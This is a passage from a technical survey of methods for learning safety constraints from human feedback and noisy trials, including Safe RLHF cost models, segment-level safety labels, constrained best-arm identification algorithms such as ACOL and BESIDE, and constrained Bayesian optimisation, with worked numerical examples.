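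Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. It then assigns a probability of 95 percent to the correct ranking, 88 percent to the "unsafe" label and 73 percent to the "safe" label. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the ranking at 95 percent, but the probability of the "safe" label drops to 12 percent. Training on the labels would push the costs back down, while training on the rankings alone would not correct the shift.

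Dai and colleagues say they want every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limit the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. They enforce this limit with a penalty weight that changes during training. Without a margin, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one of 8 would pass, since their average is −0.1. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of problem "safety compensation", and the coin toss between controllers A and C had the same flaw.

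*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of their method on Alpaca-7B, a small language model that others had trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this kind of training also lowered the harm scores of Alpaca-7B's answers to adversarial prompts. A learned cost model assigned those scores, so the result depends on whether its zero point correctly separates safe answers from harmful ones. *Safe RLHF-V*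 (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images, using labels for the level of harm.

### Labels on stretches of behaviour

A language model's answer can be treated as a single choice, but a drive consists of many moments, and one label for the whole drive doesn't show which of them were unsafe. Chirra and colleagues study a problem close to the car manufacturer's, with a known reward and an unknown safety cost. Their evaluator watches a complete run, then labels consecutive segments of it, marking a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. The method learns from these labels which moments are unsafe, and the designer decides how many to allow.

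In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its moments is safe. This product becomes tiny over long segments, which makes training unstable. Even if every moment is 99 percent likely to be safe, a segment of 500 moments has only a 0.7 percent chance of being safe. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every moment the label of its segment and train a classifier on the individual moments.

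Labelling whole segments makes the classifier too cautious. Suppose a harmless kind of braking often happens just before a collision, so that it appears in 30 unsafe segments and 20 safe ones. The classifier gives it a 40 percent probability of being safe and marks it as unsafe. If the evaluator is always right, the classifier cannot make the opposite error of marking an unsafe moment as safe, because an unsafe moment never appears in a segment labelled safe. With enough data, a policy that satisfies the limit on the learned cost therefore also satisfies the limit on the true cost. Labelling every moment separately is the only sure way to remove the excess caution.

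Chirra and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated control tasks, using a script that knew the true costs instead of a human evaluator. In seven of them, the method earned roughly 80 percent or more of the reward from the best run of a standard method that was given the true cost. In a task that requires a simulated car to stay within an area, with one label per run, it earned only about two-thirds of the standard method's best reward and broke the limit on 0.5 percent of steps. Loosening the limit slightly increased the reward, which suggests that excess caution was part of the problem.

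They also used three scenarios in the driving simulator from Lindner and colleagues' study: changing lanes, a blocked road and overtaking. An untrained policy drove so badly that almost any long segment would have been unsafe, so the script labelled each step separately. The trained policies were about as safe as those trained on the true cost, but few passengers would want to label every step of a drive.

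To reduce the number of labels, the method collects feedback only on runs that contain enough unfamiliar situations. In one comparison, it used about 1,950 queries and got better results than other ways of choosing runs did with 2,000. The feedback came from a script that never made mistakes, so these numbers are probably optimistic for human evaluators.

### Stopping the system

When a passenger presses a stop button, the learner finds out that the passenger objected and when. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek studied this kind of feedback in *Learning constraints from human stop-feedback in reinforcement learning* (2023), which Chirra and colleagues cite.

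A stop can narrow down a threshold quickly. In the earlier highway example, one extra step above the speed limit raised a drive's constraint value from 0.90 to 1.20. If the passenger always stops the car as soon as the total passes the threshold, and stops it right after that step, the threshold lies between 0.90 and 1.20. A verdict on the complete drive would show only that the threshold is below 1.20.

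Real stops are harder to interpret. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during a one-second reaction, so it may be doing something harmless by the time the passenger presses the button. Nervous passengers may stop the car before anything goes wrong, and then nobody finds out whether anything would have. A stop also does not show whether the passenger objected to the latest manoeuvre or to the cumulative effect of the drive. A passenger who does not stop the car may not have been paying attention.

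### Reward comparisons with safety labels

In Safe RLHF, people compare answers for harm and also label them. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, drop the harm comparisons, which they consider scarce and costly to collect. Their method, PreSa, presented at AAMAS 2026, learns from recorded behaviour. People compare two segments by how well they accomplish the task and label each segment safe or unsafe.

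PreSa trains a policy directly, without separate reward and cost models. It starts with a policy that imitates the recordings, then makes the behaviour in preferred segments more likely. It must also make the behaviour in safe segments more likely and the behaviour in unsafe segments less likely. PreSa converts these changes in likelihood into a probability that the policy classifies each segment correctly, and the average probability must reach a set level, such as 0.95. That level measures agreement with the labels rather than how dangerous the behaviour is, so an inspector cannot read a limit on speed or distance from it.

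Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks, with up to 10,000 pairs of segments per task and feedback computed from the true rewards and costs. They scaled the costs so that the limit was 1. PreSa's average cost was within the limit on 31 tasks, compared with about a dozen for a version of Safe RLHF adapted to control tasks. PreSa sometimes exceeded the limit by a wide margin, and its average cost across the 21 tasks of one benchmark, SafetyGym, was 1.23. On the eight tasks of another, BulletGym, its average cost was twice the limit with 100 pairs and 0.84 with 2,000.

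They also reversed some of the feedback at random. The table shows what happened in a task with a simulated drone.

| Share reversed | Cost, labels reversed | Reward, labels reversed | Cost, comparisons reversed | Reward, comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 1.41 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

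Wrong safety labels caused the drone to exceed the limit, while its reward rose slightly. When the comparisons were wrong instead, it stayed within the limit but lost most of its reward. A designer who can check only some of the feedback should therefore start with the safety labels, at least for a task like this one.

The final experiment used human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Besides the task comparisons and safety labels, people gave general comparisons that considered both performance and safety. Gong and colleagues trained a separate policy on the general comparisons alone. Evaluators who did not know which method had produced each drive rated 85 percent of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 77 percent for the policy trained on general comparisons and 63 percent for the adapted Safe RLHF. PreSa also did best at completing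 the tasks.

Comparing PreSa with the general-comparison policy directly tests whether to separate safety from the reward, and neither method assumes that preferences are linear in the features. But with roughly 60 drives per method, the gap between 85 and 77 percent is about five drives, which could easily be chance. PreSa also received two safety labels for each pair in addition to the comparison, so its advantage may come from the extra labels rather than from treating safety as a constraint.

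## Finding the best feasible option when the constraint is linear

If the constraint is linear, a verdict on one controller is also evidence about every controller with similar features, so it is possible to prove how many verdicts a learner needs. Lindner and colleagues proved such results for a problem they call *constrained linear best-arm identification*.

Each arm is a feature vector x from a finite set. Its reward is θ·x and its constraint value is φ·x, where θ and φ are lists of weights, one per feature. The learner knows the arms and θ but not φ. In each trial it picks an arm, which may break the constraint, and observes φ·x plus noise that averages zero. It must name the arm with the highest reward among those with φ·x ≤ τ, using as few trials as possible, and its probability of error must be at most δ.

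### What makes a problem hard

Suppose the learner divides its trials among the arms in fixed proportions, giving arm x a share λ(x), and the noise has a variance of 1. After n trials, the variance of its estimate of φ·x is V(x)/n, where

V(x) = xᵀA⁻¹x and A = Σ λ(x) xxᵀ

V(x) is small for arms that resemble the ones tested often and large for arms whose features the plan rarely tests. If two arms each have a single feature, equal to 1, and the features are different, testing each arm half the time gives V = 2 for both, because half the trials give no information about that arm.

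Lindner and colleagues proved that, with normally distributed noise, the expected number of trials is at least

2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) × max V(x) / (φ·x − τ)²

where the maximum covers only the arms whose reward is at least as high as that of the correct answer. The first factor depends on how sure the learner has to be. For a 5 percent chance of error it is about 4.2. The second factor, under the plan that makes it as small as possible, measures the difficulty of the problem itself. Call it H.

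The fraction compares the uncertainty in an arm's constraint value with that value's distance from the threshold. The learner must estimate the value with an error smaller than this distance to tell which side of the threshold it is on. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the distance quadruples the number of trials needed.

The restriction to high-reward arms arises because the proof is based on the smallest change in φ that would change the correct answer. The learner must collect enough data to rule that change out. The answer changes only if the best feasible arm becomes infeasible or an infeasible arm with a higher reward becomes feasible, so the feasibility of arms with lower rewards doesn't matter.

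Of the three controllers in the earlier example, C therefore doesn't count, and A is easy to rule out because its discomfort of 9 is well above the limit of 5. B's discomfort is exactly 5, so its distance from the limit is zero and the bound is infinite, which means no finite number of noisy trials can settle whether B is allowed. A manufacturer with a controller like B has to either tolerate a small violation or exclude controllers that are too close to the limit to judge.

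Lindner and colleagues also show that H is at most d/m², where d is the number of features and m is the distance from the threshold to the nearest arm. Some problems reach this bound. Suppose ten arms have no features in common, each lies 0.05 from the threshold, and only the one with the lowest reward is feasible. The learner has to check all ten, and trying one gives no information about the others, so H = 10/0.05² = 4,000.

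### Testing only what could still change the answer

The algorithm *Adaptive Constraint Learning* (ACOL) works in rounds and keeps a list of uncertain arms. It removes an arm when the arm's confidence interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, or when its reward is lower than that of an arm already shown to be feasible. ACOL starts each round by choosing what share of trials to give each arm to minimize the largest V(x) on the list. It may test arms it has removed if they give information about those still listed. It then runs enough trials to make every listed arm's confidence interval narrower than a set width, which halves each round. When the list is empty, ACOL returns the arm with the highest reward among those shown to be feasible.

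A test problem with mostly irrelevant features shows the benefit. It has ten features and eleven arms. Each of the first nine arms has a different one of the first nine features set to 1 and all others set to 0. The last two arms have only the tenth feature, at 0.95 and 1.05. Reward and constraint value both equal the tenth feature, and the threshold is 1. The first nine arms are therefore feasible but have zero reward, the tenth is the best feasible arm, and the eleventh slightly exceeds the threshold.

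Only the last two arms have enough reward to count, and both depend on one unknown weight. Putting every trial on the eleventh arm gives V = 1 for that arm and 0.82 for the tenth. The difficulty is therefore 1/0.05² = 400, a tenth of the worst case of 4,000 for this many features and this margin. With unit noise and a 5 percent chance of error, the lower bound is about 1,700 trials.

ACOL doesn't know at the start which arms count. Its formula for the length of round t, leaving aside a small allowance for rounding shares to whole trials, is

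2^(2t+3) × ln(number of arms × t²/δ²) × ρ

where ρ is the smallest value that the largest V(x) on the list can take. For this problem, the formula gives:

| Round | Uncertain arms | ρ | Interval width reached | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 0.5 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 5,400 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.0625 | 22,900 |

The first round has to cover all ten features. It shows that the nine worthless arms are feasible, since they lie a full unit from the threshold, so ACOL can use every later trial on the eleventh arm. Continuing to measure all eleven arms equally well would take ten times as many trials per round. With unit noise, ACOL will nearly always finish after the fourth round, at about 32,000 trials.

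That is still 19 times the lower bound. The proven upper bound is looser again:

8 ln(number of arms × T²/δ²) × T × H′ + T

where T is the number of rounds that are certain to be enough, five in this case. H′ is calculated like H, except that the maximum covers every arm. For the test problem H′ is 409, hardly more than H, but the other factors bring the total to about 190,000.

On other problems, H′ can be far too large. Suppose we add a twelfth arm with a low reward, a feature of its own and a constraint value 0.001 from the threshold. This leaves the lower bound unchanged but raises H′ to at least a million. ACOL would do much better than this bound suggests, because it drops the arm as soon as it has shown that a better one is feasible. Lindner and colleagues accurately say that the bounds match in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, but not on every problem.

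### Why ACOL throws data away

ACOL discards all its observations at the end of each round because ordinary confidence intervals are valid only if the learner chose its trials without looking at the results. Suppose half of all passengers would accept a controller, and the learner asks a second passenger only if the first one accepts. The recorded approval rate is 0 percent half the time, 50 percent a quarter of the time, and 100 percent a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5 percent instead of 50, because the learner stops asking after an initial rejection but not after an initial acceptance.

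ACOL fixes its plan before each round, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid within the round. Discarding data from earlier rounds does less harm than one might expect, because each round tends to be several times as long as the previous one. In the test problem, the first three rounds make up 29 percent of the trials. A bigger drawback is that the algorithm can't stop in the middle of a long round, even when the answer is already clear.

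A greedy variant, G-ACOL, keeps all its data. After every trial it updates the list and tests the arm with the largest remaining uncertainty. It needs *adaptive* intervals, which remain valid however the learner chooses its trials. The standard formula makes these wider than fixed ones by a factor of about the square root of the number of features. For the test problem, fixed intervals extend 3.3 standard errors to either side of the estimate, while adaptive ones extend about 11 after 1,000 trials. The number of trials needed grows with the square of the width, so the guarantee for G-ACOL can require roughly ten times as many trials.

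### Results in simulation

Lindner and colleagues compared ACOL with uniform sampling, with a fixed plan that measures all arms equally well, and with an *oracle*, which uses the true constraint values to plan its trials but must still collect the data. They ran each method 30 times on the problems with irrelevant features and on a second family of problems with arms drawn at random from a sphere, where the two closest arms determine the constraint. Every method found the right answer. ACOL came close to the oracle and needed fewer trials than uniform sampling or the fixed plan in every case. As the number of irrelevant features grew, uniform sampling and the fixed plan needed more and more trials, while ACOL and the oracle did not.

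With the intervals that theory prescribes, G-ACOL did worse than ACOL. The researchers then replaced the formula for the intervals' width with a constant that they tuned lightly on one of the test problems. This reduced the number of trials by orders of magnitude, and the answers were still always correct. G-ACOL was usually the best of the tuned methods, but on the sphere problems it did worse than a simpler rule that tests the uncertain arm with the highest reward.

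The tuned intervals are more conservative on these problems than they look. With the chosen constant, they extend half a standard error on each side if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. But the noise in the synthetic problems had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the intervals extended ten standard errors on each side. Much of the saving probably came from this low noise, which the original formula did not account for.

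The driving experiment had no such slack, because a yes-or-no verdict near the threshold has a standard deviation close to 1. With the same constant, the interval would contain a controller's true value only about 38 percent of the time. The researchers tried a range of interval widths, and above a certain width every run picked the right controller.

ACOL needed about 100,000 trials to choose a controller in the version with guarantees, and about 1,000 in the version with tuned intervals. Results were similar in two other scenarios, one with a different goal and one with a blocked road.

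A formula simulated all these verdicts, with exactly the kind of noise that the theory assumes. At one minute per ride, a real passenger would need nearly 1,700 hours for 100,000 trials and about 17 hours for 1,000. By comparison, participants in the mini-golf study answered 15 questions for each method. A manufacturer could divide 1,000 rides among many people, but it would then be learning a limit for the group. It would also have to choose the width of the intervals without knowing the right answer, whereas the researchers knew it and could check whether a given width led to it.

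### When the reward is unknown too

In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) studied the harder problem in which the learner must also discover the reward. There can be several linear constraints, each with a known threshold, and each trial gives a noisy reading of the reward and of every constraint. The learner may again run infeasible trials. Their algorithm, BESIDE, accepts a small tolerance ε. The arm it returns may have a reward up to ε below the best and exceed a threshold by up to ε, which avoids the impossible case of a controller exactly at the limit.

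An arm can now be wrong because it violates the constraint or because another feasible arm is better, and one of these may be much easier to show than the other. Camilleri and colleagues illustrate this with three unrelated arms. The numbers below are made up to fit their description. The number of samples needed to show either is one over the squared gap, before the confidence factor.

| Arm | Reward below the best by | Distance from threshold | Easiest thing to show | Cost |
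|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct answer) | – | 0.5, feasible | It is feasible | 4 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.5, infeasible | It is infeasible | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.01, infeasible | Its reward is lower | 4 |

BESIDE's bound on the number of samples grows with the sum of these figures, 12. A learner that first sorted all the arms into feasible and infeasible would need on the order of 10,000 samples for the third arm alone, and one that first looked for the highest reward would need as many to separate the first two. In the setting of Lindner and colleagues, the sum would fall to 4, because the learner would already know that the second and third arms have lower rewards and would only have to show that the first is feasible.

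BESIDE starts without information about whether each arm is easier to rule out as infeasible or as worse than a safe alternative. It works in rounds with a shrinking tolerance. In each round, it first allocates trials to estimate the constraint values, using few of them on arms that already look clearly infeasible or clearly worse than a safe alternative. It then allocates separate trials to compare the rewards of the remaining arms with that of the best arm it has shown to be safe.

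The two kinds of trial differ because the best way to measure the difference between arms may not be the best way to measure each arm. Suppose two controllers differ greatly in a feature that affects only the reward, and slightly in one that affects only safety. The plan that best measures the difference between them devotes almost all its trials to the first feature, but which controller is allowed depends on the second. Camilleri and colleagues constructed a problem like this where a learner that measures only differences needs on the order of 1/ε³ trials, compared with 1/ε² for BESIDE. At ε = 0.01, that is a hundred times as many, ignoring constants. In a second problem, measuring only each arm is wasteful by a factor of about ten at the same tolerance.

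In the worst case, the number of trials BESIDE needs grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. This assumes that every trial measures every constraint, so a passenger judging safety, smoothness and noise separately would have to answer three questions after each ride.

In experiments with up to 100 unrelated arms, BESIDE needed at best half as many trials as a method that settled feasibility first. The exact algorithm is impractical for large problems, so the researchers also tested a simplified version on a classification task: predicting from census data which people earn more than $50,000 a year, while limiting the share of positive predictions that were wrong. The simplified version needed about half as many labelled examples as random sampling to reach a given error share.

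BESIDE does not match its lower bound on every problem either. The bound counts only the trials needed to verify an answer when the learner is already given that answer and the easiest way to rule out each other arm. In practice, a learner must also use trials to learn both. Camilleri and colleagues suspect that the bound is too low rather than that the algorithm uses more trials than necessary, but they do not prove this.

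### Separate tests for reward and feasibility

In Cai and Kandasamy's drug-discovery problem, the learner chooses an arm and which of its qualities to test in each trial. Their algorithm focuses on the two arms that seem most likely to perform best. It tests the performance of both. If it has not yet shown that an arm is feasible, it also tests the constraint that the arm seems most likely to break. The algorithm can reject an arm after finding one broken constraint, but it must check every constraint before accepting one.

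They compared their algorithm with two obvious strategies on problems with five arms and three constraints. The table shows the number of tests each strategy needed as a multiple of the algorithm's.

| Problem | Feasibility first | Performance first |
|---|---|---|
| All better-performing arms are infeasible | 0.58 | 3.09 |
| All arms are feasible | 3.13 | 0.84 |
| Mixed | 4.00 | 3.47 |

Each simple strategy performs best on the problem that suits it, so a laboratory that knows which kind of problem it has may not need the more complex algorithm. On the mixed problem, both simple strategies need at least three times as much data as that algorithm.

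They also simulated a search for the best dose of an arthritis drug, using figures from a published trial. The limits were a 50 percent chance of any adverse event and a 25 percent chance of infection. The 300-milligram dose worked for the most patients, 54 percent, but 61 percent had an adverse event. The best feasible dose was 150 milligrams, which worked for 47 percent. The lowest dose, 25 milligrams, exceeded the adverse-event limit by only 1.9 percentage points, so showing that it is infeasible would take 1/0.019², or about 2,800, in the same units as before. Showing that it is less effective than 150 milligrams takes 64. The placebo also exceeded the adverse-event limit, at 58 percent, so that limit is a poor measure of harm from the drug.

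As the permitted error shrinks towards zero, the number of tests matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. But Cai and Kandasamy don't assume a linear structure, so testing one arm gives no information about the others. That is reasonable when choosing among five doses, but unworkable with thousands of controllers.

### With a fixed number of trials

*Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* studies problems with a fixed number of trials in which the reward and the constraint are both linear and unknown. After n trials, the probability of error shrinks roughly like e^(−Γn), where Γ depends on the easiest mistake to make. The learner could choose an infeasible arm with a higher reward, a feasible arm with a lower reward, or an infeasible arm with a lower reward, or it could wrongly reject the correct arm. The third mistake is harder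 to make because evidence about both the reward and the constraint counts against that arm.

The algorithm treats the search as a game between two players. One proposes values for the unknown weights under which the current favourite would be the wrong choice. The other shifts the trials towards arms that would rule out those values. The paper proves that no method can achieve a larger Γ. In a test on 20 films, the algorithm had to find the one that viewers of one website rated highest among those rated below 7.5 on another. Over 5,000 trials, it was right more often than the two methods it was compared with.

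The earlier formula is a special case of this one. If the noise in the reward shrinks to zero, the reward is effectively known, and mistakes about arms with lower rewards become impossible. Only the correct arm and the infeasible arms with higher rewards still matter, and these are the same arms that count for Lindner and colleagues. With unit noise, Γ then equals 1/(2H). For the problem with irrelevant features, H is 400, so roughly every 1,800 additional trials would make an error ten times less likely.

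The guarantee concerns the probability that the learner's own model assigns to a wrong answer, not how often the algorithm would be wrong over many repetitions. For the long-run error rate, *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) proves that with three or more arms, even the problem without constraints has no single measure of difficulty like the one that exists when the learner fixes the error and lets the number of trials vary. Adding constraints can't remove this obstacle, because a constraint with a very high threshold rules nothing out. Weaker guarantees are still possible. For a related problem, *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2026) gives an algorithm whose error probability matches a lower bound up to constants.

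### When the answer may be a mixture

Another line of work lets the learner recommend a mixture of arms. *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2023) gives the example of choosing dishes for a person with nutritional limits, where the best choice may be a combination of dishes. The limits can make the search easier or harder, depending on the person. In that paper, the learner knows the constraints.

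*Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) extends the problem to constraints that the learner must estimate. Its method plans trials using a set of mixtures that might still be feasible given the data so far. The method keeps this set large enough that it is very unlikely to exclude the true optimum, and the set shrinks as data accumulate. The method balances learning about the reward against learning about the constraints by using adjustable weights like those in Lagrangian duality.

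Small errors in the constraints can have large effects. In an example with three arms, shifting one constraint by 0.005 changed the optimal mixture and raised the number of trials needed to on the order of 40,000. Das and Basu therefore accept any feasible mixture whose reward is within a chosen distance of the best.

They give two algorithms, LATS and LAGEX. As the permitted error approaches zero, LATS needs at most 1 + s times as many trials as the lower bound for known constraints, where s grows as the optimal mixture approaches one of the limits. This is a weakness because the optimal mixture usually uses up one of the limits. LAGEX removes the extra factor. In simulations, it needed the fewest trials of the methods that had to estimate the constraints. On a hard problem, it needed only slightly more trials than methods that were given the constraints, but on an easy problem the difference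 was clear.

Das and Basu present their setting as a generalisation of several earlier ones, including preference constraints. But it gives a different answer when a passenger's limit applies to each ride. With the three controllers, its solution would be the coin toss between A and C, not B. "Linear" also has another meaning here, because the average discomfort is linear in the probabilities of the mixture, not in the features of the controllers. Each controller has its own unknown discomfort, which the learner has to measure separately.

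## Constraints of unknown shape: Gaussian-process methods

A linear constraint can be wrong for a quality like braking, which may be uncomfortable when it is too gentle or too hard. A designer who doesn't know the shape of the constraint can model its value with a Gaussian process, and use a second one for the reward if that is also unknown.

Searching with such a model is called *Bayesian optimisation*. The learner fits the model to the trials so far, rates every candidate by a formula (the *acquisition function*), tries the candidate with the highest rating, and refits the model. The methods below allow trials that break the constraint.

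### Improvement times the chance of feasibility

Gelbart and colleagues rate a candidate by

expected improvement × probability of feasibility

Gardner and colleagues published the same rule in the same year, and Wang Lin, Ungredda and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimisation*, trace it back to 1998. The improvement is the amount by which the candidate's reward exceeds that of the best option the learner already believes to be feasible, or zero if it falls short. When the designer knows the reward, as with calories or travel time, this is a subtraction. The probability of feasibility is

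Φ((τ − μ) / σ)

where μ is the predicted constraint value, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table shows three candidates when the limit on discomfort is 5.

| Candidate | Improvement | Predicted discomfort | Standard deviation | Chance that it is feasible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0 | 5.5 | 1 | 31% | 0.62 |
| E | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 84% | 0.84 |
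| F | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3 | 43% | 0.87 |

The learner tries E rather than D because E will probably be allowed, even though it offers half the improvement. F has the same predictions as D, but the learner is less certain of them, so F's discomfort is more likely to be below 5, which is enough to put F ahead of E.

Doubling the rewards doubles every score, so the order of the candidates stays the same. With the fixed penalty weight in the example of the three controllers, doubling the rewards could change the order.

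If the reward is unknown, the learner averages the improvement over the values the reward might take. A candidate whose predicted reward equals the current best, with a standard deviation of 1, has an expected improvement of 0.40, because it may turn out better and a worse result counts as zero. Until the learner finds a candidate it believes to be feasible, there is no current best to improve on, so Gelbart and colleagues choose candidates by their probability of feasibility alone.

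Tastings produce counts of people, which a Gaussian process does not describe well. For the cookie, Gelbart and colleagues give each recipe a hidden score g, which can be any real number, and assume that a share Φ(g) of customers like it. The 95 percent rule requires a score of at least 1.64. Suppose the model predicts a score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a score of 2.0, 98 percent of customers would like the recipe, but the chance that it meets the rule is only 76 percent.

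When there are several constraints, the learner multiplies the probabilities that each one holds, as if the constraints were independent. The user sets a required confidence for each constraint, not for all of them together. If three constraints each hold with 95 percent confidence, the chance that all three hold could be as low as 85 percent.

The rule also scores a candidate only on the result of the next trial, so one that is almost certainly infeasible scores close to zero, however much trying it would reveal about the others. In the toy problem of Lindner and colleagues, infeasible arms were the most informative to try. Wang Lin and colleagues instead build on the *knowledge gradient*, an acquisition function that rates a trial by how much it is expected to improve the learner's final recommendation.

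### Testing reward and constraint separately

Since a calorie count costs far less than a tasting, the learner also has to choose which test to run. Scoring each kind of test on its own creates what Gelbart and colleagues describe as a chicken-and-egg problem. In an unexplored region, neither a good taste result nor a good calorie result can produce a new best recipe alone, because the other value is still unknown. Each test therefore looks worthless, and the learner never leaves the region it has already explored.

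Their solution is to choose the recipe first, using the full score, and then choose the test. The learner picks the test that should give the largest reduction per unit of cost in its uncertainty about where the best feasible recipe lies. On a standard two-dimensional test function with a circular feasible region, the method found a feasible point with a value of 0.48 (the lowest possible was 0.40) after 33 tests of the reward and 17 of the constraint.

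When there are many constraints, often only a few affect which option is best. Wang Lin and colleagues' method compares how much benefit each test gives for the resources it uses, whether it tests the reward alone, one constraint alone, or everything together. If testing everything together is the best choice, the method still skips any constraint that the candidate is practically certain to meet. Lin and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on standard test functions.

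They also differ in how they recommend a final option. Gelbart and colleagues accept only options that meet each constraint with the required confidence. Wang Lin and colleagues recommend the option with the highest predicted reward multiplied by its probability of feasibility. An option with a reward of 10 and a 60 percent chance of being feasible scores 6.0, while one with a reward of 6 and a 98 percent chance scores 5.9, so they would recommend the first. This makes sense if an infeasible choice is worth nothing. If it is worth −10, the second option scores higher, at 5.7 against 2.0. Wang Lin and colleagues say that this value is often best left to an expert in the application, so the final step reintroduces a penalty for breaking the constraint.

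### A constraint model against a penalised reward

Two experiments by Gelbart and colleagues come close to the fair comparison that was not possible with the linear methods, because both methods they compare use Gaussian processes. The first experiment tuned a program that finds topics in a collection of documents, requiring each topic to concentrate on a limited number of words. The second tuned a neural network limited to fewer than a million parameters. One method modelled the constraint separately, while the other used only a reward model and recorded every violation as a very bad result.

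Modelling the constraint separately worked better in both tasks. Gelbart and colleagues explain that recording violations as very bad results creates a sharp drop in the reward, which is hard for a Gaussian process to model. If the constraint has its own model, both functions can be smooth, and the jump from allowed to forbidden occurs only where the constraint function crosses its limit.

This is evidence for thresholds over penalties that does not depend on one method being more flexible than the other. The evidence is limited, because each method had only five runs and the penalised version discarded information by recording slight and gross violations as equally bad. The tasks also involved computer programs with stated limits, so the experiments show that a constraint is easier to search with but do not show that it describes people better.

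### A price that adapts

None of these experiments came with a guarantee. Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, prove one for a learner that cares about every trial, not only the final choice, but may break the constraint along the way. Reward and constraint are both unknown, and each trial gives a noisy reading of both. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Fit one Gaussian process to the rewards and another to the *excess*, which is the constraint value minus the threshold.
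2. Make an optimistic estimate of each option: the predicted reward plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and the predicted excess minus a multiple of its own.
3. Choose the option with the highest optimistic reward minus the current price times the optimistic excess.
4. Run it and observe the reward and the excess.
5. Add a small multiple of the optimistic excess to the price, keeping the price between zero and a fixed cap.

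Suppose an option has a predicted discomfort of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 5, and the learner subtracts two standard deviations from the prediction. The optimistic excess is 6 − 2 − 5 = −1, so the learner treats the option as well within the limit. After more trials, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.2 and the optimistic excess is 6 − 0.4 − 5 = 0.6. The penalty weight then rises each time the learner chooses this option, until another option looks better.

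Once the estimates are accurate, this method behaves like the changing penalty weight that alternated between controllers A and C and never settled on B. Zhou and Ji's measures allow such alternation because they add up the excess over all trials and compute regret against the best mixture of options. That suits their example of a wireless transmitter with an energy budget, but it doesn't protect a passenger whose limit applies to every ride.

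The simulation results were less alarming. On artificial functions, Zhou and Ji's algorithms broke the constraint in at most 5 of 10,000 trials. On financial data with occasional extreme values, two versions averaged 21 and 47 violations.

The proof shows that total regret and total violation each grow at most like Γ√T over T trials, ignoring constants and logarithms, where Γ is the maximum information gain. If Γ grows slowly enough, both totals are *sublinear*, meaning that their averages per trial fall towards zero.

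The guarantee requires the cap in the fifth step to be at least 4B/δ. B limits how large and irregular the reward function can be, and δ is the margin by which some option or mixture of options stays below the limit on average. A designer does not need to know a safe option in advance, but does need some idea of this margin, which is hard to estimate when nobody knows what passengers will accept. Halving the margin doubles the smallest cap allowed and part of the regret bound.

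The learner can reduce the bound on total violation to a constant, or even to zero, by adding a *slack* ε to the excess when it updates the penalty weight. This treats the limit as slightly stricter than it is. Suppose the total violation of the stricter limit over T trials is at most 5√T. Over 10,000 trials that is 500, which a slack of 0.05 per trial offsets exactly. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the margin δ is 1, the stricter limit reduces reward by at most 0.1 per trial. Over 40,000 trials, a slack of 0.025 is enough, and the most reward lost per trial falls to 0.05.

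### Information gain as a measure of difficulty

For T trials, the maximum information gain is

Γ = ½ ln det(I + K / noise variance)

where I is the identity matrix and K is the table of kernel similarities between the options tried, chosen to make Γ as large as possible. Take 100 trials, with noise half as large as the typical variation of the function. If the kernel treats all options as unrelated, every trial of a new option reveals 1.16 bits, for a total of 116. If it treats them as identical, the trials all measure the same number and together reveal 4.3 bits. Real kernels fall in between, and the more similarity the kernel assumes, the less there is to find out.

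For a linear function, Γ grows in proportion to the number of features times the logarithm of T, but for Matérn kernels it grows faster, as a power of T. Zhou and Ji describe their bounds as sublinear for commonly used kernels, but the bounds are sublinear for a Matérn kernel only if its smoothness is more than half the number of features. With the common smoothness of 2.5, the guarantee covers at most four features.

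Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement*, used information gain to prove the first convergence rates for improvement times probability of feasibility, the rule that practitioners had been using for years. They bound the gap between the best feasible option found so far and the best that exists. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and d features, the bound after t trials shrinks roughly like

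t^(−ν/(2ν + d))

With a smoothness of 2.5, halving the bound takes about 9 times as many trials with three features, 21 times as many with six and 111 times as many with twelve. For the smoother bell-shaped kernel, the main factor is 1/√t for any number of features, but the bound also includes a power of log t whose exponent grows with the number of features. With ten features and 1,000 trials, the logarithmic factor exceeds 40,000, while √t is about 32.

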